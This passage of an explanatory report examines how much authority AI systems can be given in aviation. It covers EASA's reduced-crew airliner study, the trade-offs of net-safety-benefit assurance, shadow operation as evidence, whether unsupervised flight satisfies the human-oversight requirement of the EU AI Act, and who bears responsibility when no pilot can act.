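A lack of time justifies only a short action, not authority over the rest of the flight. Auto GCAS takes over because a pilot about to hit the ground has no time left to react, but the pilot has time again a few seconds later. Rutten and colleagues assume that in airliners with one pilot at the controls, the autopilot would similarly fly the collision-avoidance manoeuvre by itself while the pilot monitors it.

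The claim that the machine performs better than a person can support routine unsupervised flight, but it needs the most evidence. That evidence includes figures on how much harm needless overrides cause, which nobody has yet.

A system used only as a last resort can be much less reliable than one used in routine flight. If an emergency landing system succeeds in 29 representative trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than one time in ten. That would be good enough when the alternative is a crash. A system that flies routinely exposes passengers to its errors every hour, including the hours in which a pilot would have flown safely. It therefore has to meet the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic failures, which flight testing cannot demonstrate.

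### EASA's study of reduced-crew airliners

Airliners are a good test of these arguments because manufacturers have proposed removing a pilot who is present and able to act. European rules require two pilots on commercial jets, and manufacturers approached EASA with two ideas for changing this. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), a possible later step, one pilot would fly alone for the whole flight.

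Both concepts keep a person at the controls, so neither is Level 3B in normal flight, and neither necessarily involves AI. But if the lone pilot collapses in eMCO, the aircraft has to fly safely on its own until the other pilot is awake and ready. In SiPO, nobody else is on the flight deck, so the automation or someone on the ground would have to land the aircraft.

EASA commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to find out whether these operations could be as safe as flying with two pilots. The researchers interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They studied eMCO periods of 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake and brief the resting pilot.

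Detecting incapacitation was one of the main problems. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots simulated subtle incapacitation and their fellow crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. A crew member may notice sweating, a change in skin colour or an illogical input, and can ask the pilot a question to find out more. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Cameras can measure how far a pilot's eyes are closed, but sunglasses and changing light may make the measurements unreliable. Software that looks for unusual inputs has little data during cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch anything for long periods.

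Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, they would take seven and a half minutes on average to notice, five times as long as a colleague in the next seat. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

Fatigue is a more common problem than sudden collapse. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots also said they were bored throughout. A detector would therefore pick up many sleeping pilots for each one who was seriously ill. A loud alarm would wake most of the sleeping pilots, which is another reason for a system to prompt the pilot before it acts.

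Waking the resting pilot doesn't immediately restore a two-person crew. Grogginess after sleep, known as sleep inertia, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes, while an airliner flies more than 500 kilometres. Pilots in the experiments found it unrealistic to wait out a fixed recovery period during an emergency, especially if the person waking up was the captain. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time.

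The lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. A runtime monitor also has difficulty checking this kind of decision. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking in general.

Toilet breaks were also a problem. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, which is shorter than the rest period studied. A pilot who had to leave the controls would count as incapacitated, and their colleague might still be half asleep.

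Some results were more favourable. The lone pilot's workload was comfortable in normal conditions, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the most difficult part of the emergency.

The study concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This does not prove that reduced crews would be more dangerous. The experiments on fatigue and sleep had few participants, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to make up for the missing pilot. But those who want the change have to prove that it would be as safe, and the researchers had found no replacement to assess for some of the missing pilot's tasks.

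### How manufacturers and pilots responded

Manufacturers had argued that cockpits were already automated enough that one pilot, with some added systems and training, could manage long stretches of cruise. They told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would have equipment to monitor the pilot's condition. AFM.aero expected Airbus to continue its research and development (*European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*, 2025).

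Pilots' organisations welcomed the result as a validation of their concerns but "not a final verdict", according to a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) has since joined the campaign against reduced crews. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the ITF describes fewer pilots as "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and demands at least two at every stage of every flight.

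Both the unions, which have jobs to protect, and the manufacturers, which have aircraft to sell, have a stake in the proposal. But its main aim was to reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights, so the ITF is right that its main purpose was not to improve safety. Even the savings are uncertain, because Rutten and colleagues found that most operating costs would stay the same unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

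The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further on AI, warning in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* against rules that might grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work "at the current level of technological maturity". Taken literally, this would stop a trained model from landing an aircraft whose only pilot had collapsed. The objection is convincing for an airliner with two healthy pilots, but much less so when the model gains authority only after every person has lost the ability to act.

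EASA still requires two pilots, and it now wants new cockpit technology proven with both on board before it considers removing one. It mentions a possible "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, and it would judge the benefit from experience in normal operations.

Rules for Level 3 AI are also some way off. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) reports that EASA's first proposed AI regulations cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve Level 3A systems before 2035 and expected the first Level 3B approvals in 2050.

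### Net safety benefit

The rule for acting compares the harm a system causes with the harm it prevents, but certification has traditionally considered only what happens when the system fails. The two can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. If real emergencies and false activations each occur once in a million hours, the earlier landing system with a false-activation harm of 0.01 prevents 0.9 losses per million hours and causes 0.01. It saves 90 times as many aircraft as it destroys, but the rate at which it destroys them, 10⁻⁸ per hour, is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on a large aeroplane.

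EASA has already given some credit for benefits in small aircraft. EASA's *Net Safety Benefit* (2021) says that equipment such as automatic stabilisation could have helped in many accidents with small helicopters, but that the cost of certification often keeps it out of them. An applicant whose equipment improves safety may therefore ask for a development assurance level (DAL) one step lower, for example C instead of B. The policy has several limits:

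- It covers only certain single-engine aeroplanes and small rotorcraft.
- The equipment must address a safety concern that EASA has already identified.
- The change may not give the aircraft a new operational capability, such as permission to fly on instruments.
- EASA will not accept DAL D for a catastrophic failure condition.

A dedicated board at EASA decides each case because the assessment is, in the agency's words, "somewhat subjective".

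According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 03 would extend the idea to AI. A board would again decide whether to grant a one-level reduction, this time to an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer. The level could not fall below a fixed minimum, and no reduction would be allowed for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

An example shows why EASA might accept the trade. Suppose a system would prevent ten accidents if every aircraft had it. With every aircraft equipped, the fully assured version would also cause one accident, but it is so expensive that only a fifth of aircraft get it, so the net gain is a fifth of nine, or 1.8 accidents prevented. A cheaper version with less assurance would cause three, but every aircraft gets it, so the net gain is seven.

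The main objection is that EASA would accept weaker evidence at approval in return for a benefit that is only a forecast. If the system prevents two accidents instead of ten, the less rigorously developed version causes one more accident than it prevents, while the more rigorously developed one still does slightly more good than harm. Less rigorous development could also be part of the reason the system prevents fewer accidents, because errors can stop a system from helping as well as make it dangerous. And since a DAL is not a failure rate, nobody can calculate how many extra accidents lowering it by one level would cause.

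The forecast is most reliable when a system addresses a familiar type of accident and the operation otherwise stays the same. The 2021 policy's ban on new capabilities is valuable because it helps keep the operation the same. If an airline could install an AI co-pilot, claim the safety benefit and then remove a human pilot, the forecast would be based on an operation that no longer existed. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* mentions no such ban in the new draft, and EASA would do well to include one.

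EASA told the September conference of Asia-Pacific authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". A lower assurance level is compatible with that statement only if the expectation applies to the safety of the whole operation. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as everything else on the aircraft, which applies the expectation to each system.

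For Level 3B, the reduction would probably matter most for functions whose failure would be hazardous. If EASA allowed it inside an AI component, a cut from DAL B to DAL C would bring those functions within the ceiling in Issue 02. The reduction would not make the landing system described above acceptable if the new policy, like the 2021 one, left the probability limits unchanged. That system would need fewer false activations, or an easy way for a healthy pilot to cancel them.

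### Shadow operation and gradual release

A forecast becomes more credible if the system has already run on real flights. In shadow operation, people fly the aircraft while the system receives live data and records what it would have done. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft would let applicants use this kind of service experience as evidence.

Shadow operation measures false activations very well. An incapacitation detector could run silently on normal two-pilot flights, where every alarm about a healthy pilot would count as an error. Showing with 95% confidence that it raises fewer than 90 false alarms per million hours would take about 33,000 hours without a false alarm. A fleet flying 3 million hours a year would log that many hours in four days.

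Measuring how often the detector misses an emergency would take far longer. The same fleet would have about three sudden incapacitations a year at the illustrative rate. Engineers would need 29 cases without a miss to show that the detector catches more than 90% of them, which would take almost ten years. They could ask pilots to act out incapacitation in a simulator, as in the 1971 experiment, but a pilot who is acting may not behave like one having a stroke.

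In shadow operation, the system's decisions are also never carried out, so nobody can observe their consequences. If the system would have diverted to one airport but the crew chose another and landed safely, nobody learns how the system's diversion would have ended. For a model that steers the aircraft, the problem begins within seconds, because its first command would have changed all its later inputs. Engineers can continue the flight in simulation from the point of disagreement, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator.

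The next step is to let the system act while a pilot can still override it. This tests the real consequences of its actions, but pilots will sometimes step in before a mistake becomes dangerous, so a clean accident record is weak evidence that the system would be safe without them. Suppose pilots intervene 1,000 times in 3 million flight hours, and later analysis shows that 30 of those flights would have crashed otherwise. The fleet has had no accidents, but without the pilots it would have had 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour. Companies therefore have to record and analyse every intervention, including small corrections that pilots may not think worth reporting.

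EASA's proposed AI regulations would support this kind of monitoring. The agency told Halldale that organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Safety-related models would not change between controlled updates, so the service data would come from a known version.

Companies cannot extend gradual release to routine unsupervised passenger flights just by adding flight hours. In a test long enough to show with 95% confidence that a system meets an accident-rate limit, a system exactly at that limit would be expected to crash three times, which would make the test unacceptable with passengers on board. Companies can collect some of the evidence by flying small drones over empty land, where a crash may harm nobody, but they would learn little from those flights about how a model would choose between two airports with 200 people on board.

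## Human oversight in law and responsibility for decisions

If the law required a person to oversee every flight, a company could not use a Level 3B system, even with excellent evidence for it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but it applies to aircraft only indirectly. Older aviation rules make a pilot in command responsible for each flight, so an aircraft without a pilot needs another way to assign that responsibility.

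### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, covering risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Companies that put AI into medical devices must meet these requirements directly, but most of the Act does not apply to aviation and certain other sectors.

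The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restated this exception in July 2026. For high-risk systems in these sectors, the provisions that apply directly are mainly Article 6(1), which classifies them; Article 60a, on testing in real-world conditions; and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws. Article 14, on human oversight, does not apply directly, and neither do the Act's fines, which agentliability-eu puts at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching Article 14.

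*Article 108* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the European Commission to take the Section 2 requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. The duty falls on the Commission, not on manufacturers, but EASA drafts the rules and so does most of the work of incorporating the requirements.

Article 108 originally covered rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. The Omnibus added rules on aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. This matters for Level 3 because the rules on air operations set out the duties of the person in command, though the European Union calls the change a technical correction. Both sets of changes have applied since 27 July 2026.

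An AI pilot would probably count as a safety component, because the definition includes any component whose failure endangers people, which is true of almost any AI that flies an aircraft. An applicant might argue otherwise because the Omnibus's recitals exclude systems intended solely for automation from those with a "safety function", but a component can meet the definition without having a safety function.

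"Taken into account" is a fairly weak requirement. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how the same regulation treats machinery, which the Act also no longer applies to directly. For machinery, the Commission must add health and safety requirements that reflect the Act's and ensure a consistent level of protection, whereas for aviation it must consider the Act's requirements in light of the sector's own technology and institutions. The Commission could probably adapt Article 14 if it gave good reasons, but it could hardly ignore it.

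### What Article 14 requires

Article 14(1) of the Act, quoted in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, requires systems to be designed so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" (humans, as opposed to companies) while in use. The next two paragraphs, in INNOQ's *Article 14*, require that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks and that the measures suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

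Paragraph 4, as adopted in 2024, lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

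Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Legislators stated that requirement explicitly where they wanted it, as in paragraph 5, under which two people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. A supervisor who steps in only after an alert can therefore satisfy Article 14 in principle.

Level 3A systems must still be "effectively" overseen. The supervisor of 20 drones in the earlier example has a working stop command but reaches nearly half the alerts too late to prevent the crane collision, and so does not effectively oversee that hazard. A company would need to reduce the fleet, add staff or have the drone stop by itself.

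The stop requirement in Article 14 also needs adapting for aviation law. A drone can hover and a taxiing aircraft can brake, but an airliner in cruise cannot halt. The nearest equivalent is to disconnect the AI and let a trusted system fly a holding pattern, divert or land.

### Whether Level 3B can comply

The case against Level 3B is that the article requires oversight by natural persons during use, and at Level 3B nobody takes part in the operation or can override the system. A runtime monitor is not a natural person, even if it is faster and more reliable than one. The list in paragraph 4 would also make little sense if there were nobody to interpret an output or press a stop button.

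Defenders of Level 3B can answer that "in use" may refer to the system's years in service rather than each minute of each flight. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* distinguishes human monitoring of a particular automated process from high-level control over the whole system, including whether to use it at all. In its example of high-level control, an AI decides on salary increases, and people check that the overall pattern of pay stays within set limits but do not review each decision. An airline's engineers could similarly study the fleet's data, restrict its routes and ground it if performance deteriorated.

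The salary example also shows the weakness of this defence. An employer can correct an unfair salary later, but grounding the fleet after a crash cannot undo the harm to the people on board. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks, so it has to happen early enough to prevent or reduce the harm. Review between flights can do this for gradual problems, such as a camera model that performs worse each winter, but it cannot stop a single bad diversion from causing harm during the flight.

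The strict reading therefore fits routine unsupervised passenger flights better. The flexible reading is much more persuasive for an emergency landing after the only pilot collapses, or for a drone that has lost its link. In both cases, people oversaw the operation until they no longer could, and requiring an override that nobody can use would only prohibit the safest remaining option. The words "commensurate" and "as appropriate and proportionate" can accommodate such cases. The EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide between the two readings.

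### EASA's changing answer

In its 2023 roadmap, EASA still reserved Level 3B mainly for cases like keeping an aircraft safe "upon loss of human oversight", such as when a drone loses its control link. EASA expected fully autonomous products to need a further level, and thought the EU might have to update Article 14 of the AI Act, which was then still a proposal, before allowing them.

A year later, Soudain labelled this possible further level "Level 3C or 4" and made it depend on Article 14. EASA was thus planning guidance for Level 3B while leaving open whether the law permitted anything beyond it. In August 2025, EASA held a panel on human oversight in Level 3 at its annual AI conference (EASA, 2025).

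The June 2026 draft seems to take a different approach. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA designed both remote oversight and delegated oversight, which has a technical supervisor, to satisfy Article 14. If a technical supervisor counts as human oversight, EASA may not need another level or an amended law.

Parts of the Act support this. Article 14 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible. The accompanying Recital 73 mentions built-in constraints that the AI cannot override, and an independent monitor could enforce these. But the recital also calls for a system that responds to its human operator, so built-in measures seem meant to help human overseers rather than replace them.

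EASA could strengthen its case by keeping a named person above the technical overseer. That person would receive the overseer's reports, know its limits and have the power to suspend operations, but would not need to follow each flight. This would give Article 14's "natural persons" a real role, although they would still act slowly. If the Commission or a court rejected even this arrangement, Level 3B would again be limited to emergencies, and routine unsupervised flight would need the amendment EASA anticipated in 2023.

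### The state of the rules

The EU has no binding aviation rules on trustworthy AI yet, but EASA is preparing them in a project called RMT.0742. The project's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, describe EASA's plan to create a general framework first, with guidance on how to comply, and then change the rules for each area of aviation. The list of texts to amend has 17 entries, including those on aircraft design, air operations, drones and air traffic controllers.

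EASA published the general framework in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to Section 2 of the AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal prepares the industry for AI Levels 1 and 2 and covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI later.

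Comments closed in March 2026, AVweb reported. Later that year, EASA planned to publish the second proposal, which would connect the framework to the existing rules. In its September conference paper, EASA listed only the first proposal among its recent work.

Rulemaking for Level 3 is further behind because EASA based the project on Issue 02, which contains no guidance for that level. Neither planned proposal would by itself give an applicant a complete set of rules for unsupervised operation. The Omnibus delays the high-risk requirements for products to August 2028, but this does not set a deadline for aviation, because Article 108 applies whenever the Commission adopts a relevant rule.

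### What the pilot in command answers for

International rules make the pilot in command responsible for operating the aircraft lawfully, "whether manipulating the controls or not". The pilot has final authority over the aircraft during flight and may break the rules of the air when safety makes it absolutely necessary. On commercial flights in the EU, the commander is responsible for the safety of everyone on board.

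These duties still apply when a pilot uses an autopilot because the pilot can supervise and disconnect it. The same is true at Level 2, but the duties fit Level 3A less well and Level 3B not at all. If the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses and an AI lands it, the unconscious pilot may still legally be the pilot in command, but nobody on board can carry out the duties.

EU drone law partly addresses this problem. It defines a remote pilot as a person who flies the drone or, during automatic flight, monitors its course and can change it at any time. A Level 3A supervisor who may override only selected decisions after an alert does not clearly fit that definition. A 2019 regulation also recognises "autonomous operation", in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. For such flights in the medium-risk "specific" category, the company operating the drone does not have to name a remote pilot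 for each flight, but it must allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks.

European law therefore has some precedent for unsupervised flight, at least for drones. The approach is sensible because someone can carry out many of a pilot's duties, such as checking the weather and the airspace, before take-off. But a company cannot assign a person the duty to react to an unexpected danger if that person has no means of doing so. It has to give that task to a machine and accept responsibility for the choice.

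Under Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international aviation, an aircraft may fly without a pilot over another country only with that country's special permission. EASA approval alone would therefore not allow a pilotless airliner to fly from Paris to New York.

### Who could be responsible instead

EASA has told other authorities to ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but its September paper does not answer the question. The main candidates are the remote supervisor, the company operating the aircraft and the manufacturer. Which of them deserves the blame depends on who could have prevented the harm. In the example of the drone and the crane, the likely answers would be:

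| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The alert came in time, and a supervisor who was free dismissed it without checking | The supervisor |
| The alert waited while the supervisor helped another drone | The operating company, which set the workload |
| The AI did not recognise the crane and raised no alert | The manufacturer |
| The company flew the drone in fog, outside its approved conditions | The operating company |
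| The fleet had made the same mistake before, and nobody acted on the reports | The operating company and possibly the manufacturer |

Only the first case implicates the supervisor, even though the supervisor is the easiest person to identify after an accident. The danger is that the supervisor becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper, a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. Making a Level 3A supervisor responsible for everything the fleet does would satisfy the demand for a responsible human without making the flights safer. A fairer rule would hold the supervisor responsible only for problems they had the information, time and authority to deal with.

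At Level 3B, no human supervises the system's decisions, so the operating company is the natural first candidate to hold responsible. It decides where and when to fly, receives data on how the system performs and can stop using the system. But it cannot inspect a trained model well enough to find every hidden fault, so the manufacturer must remain responsible for the design and for the limits it declares.

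Compensation depends less on finding a pilot's mistake. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline is liable without proof of fault for a passenger's death or injury in an accident, up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies). Above that amount, the airline can avoid liability by showing that it was not negligent or that only a third party was at fault. An airline with no pilots could still be negligent, for instance by ignoring repeated near misses.

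New EU rules on product liability treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence, but has to show that the product was defective. Courts may presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This would help, for example, a family that could not find out why a neural network chose the wrong airport.

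In 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal for an AI liability directive, which EASA had expected to consider in its rulemaking, so the directive will not fill the remaining gaps. Under existing law, someone can usually be made to pay compensation after an accident, but it is less clear who must make the decisions that the pilot used to make.

### Pilots, industry and the ethics survey

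The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that human operators must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and keep full oversight and ultimate responsibility. It also considers AI unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can understand or trace how it reaches its decisions.

This position rules out more than Level 3, because a Level 2 system already makes some decisions automatically. The pilots are therefore objecting to a central idea of EASA's framework, that an AI can have some authority. They are right that it would be unfair to hold pilots accountable for decisions they could not control, but giving the responsibility to someone else would solve that problem just as well as keeping the authority with pilots.

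Companies have generally been more open to automation, though their positions differ. CAE, which trains pilots and makes simulators, told Halldale that EASA's proposal aims to ensure that AI meets safety expectations by design, without prescribing the technology. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez suggested that training organisations concentrate on Level 1 for now. The manufacturers plan to automate more, but Boeing's taxiing concept keeps a crew that can override the system, and Wisk's air taxi would have supervisors on the ground.

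Industry has also played a large part in shaping the guidance. EASA received 900 comments from 34 stakeholders when it consulted on the draft of Issue 02 in 2023. According to Soudain, 49% came from industry, 21% from academia and research, 15% from authorities and 4% from airlines. These comments concerned Levels 1 and 2, so they are weak evidence of how much support there is for unsupervised flight.

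EASA also surveyed aviation professionals across Europe on the ethics of AI, using eight hypothetical applications. Respondents rated their acceptance at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one application. EASA reported in September 2025 that their main concerns were the limits of AI performance, data protection, accountability and safety. They also worried that people would lose skills. A strong majority wanted robust regulation and supervision by the authorities.

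The two-thirds figure makes respondents seem more opposed to the applications than they are. If they rejected each of the eight applications independently with a probability of 13%, about 67% would reject at least one. The average, on the other hand, could hide strong opposition to a single application. For Level 3, it would be useful to know how acceptance of each application varies with the AI's authority. Passengers' views also matter, and a survey of professionals does not measure them.

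### How the FAA approaches AI

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 14, so the FAA can treat AI mainly as a matter of safety assurance. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA proposed to work within existing aviation rules, start with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards. It distinguished "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing and needs continuing assurance. It did not propose a scale of authority like EASA's levels.

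The FAA also advised against describing AI as if it were a person, because this confuses the requirements for a system with the responsibilities of people. The warning applies to EASA's description of an AI with "full authority". A system can be technically able to act without approval, but it cannot owe anyone a duty or be held responsible for a crash. EASA's levels are still useful because they require an applicant to state early what the human can do. Under the FAA's approach, more of this would have to be established in discussions of each project.

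American law also poses an obstacle to Level 3B, because the general operating rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. A company that wanted to fly without a pilot in command would need an exemption or a new rule. The proposed Part 108 would provide such a rule, but only for drones without passengers.

A manufacturer could use much of the same technical evidence in Europe and the United States, especially once EUROCAE and SAE publish their joint standard. For a Level 3B system, it would also have to persuade the European authorities that a technical overseer satisfies Article 14, a question the FAA does not have to consider.
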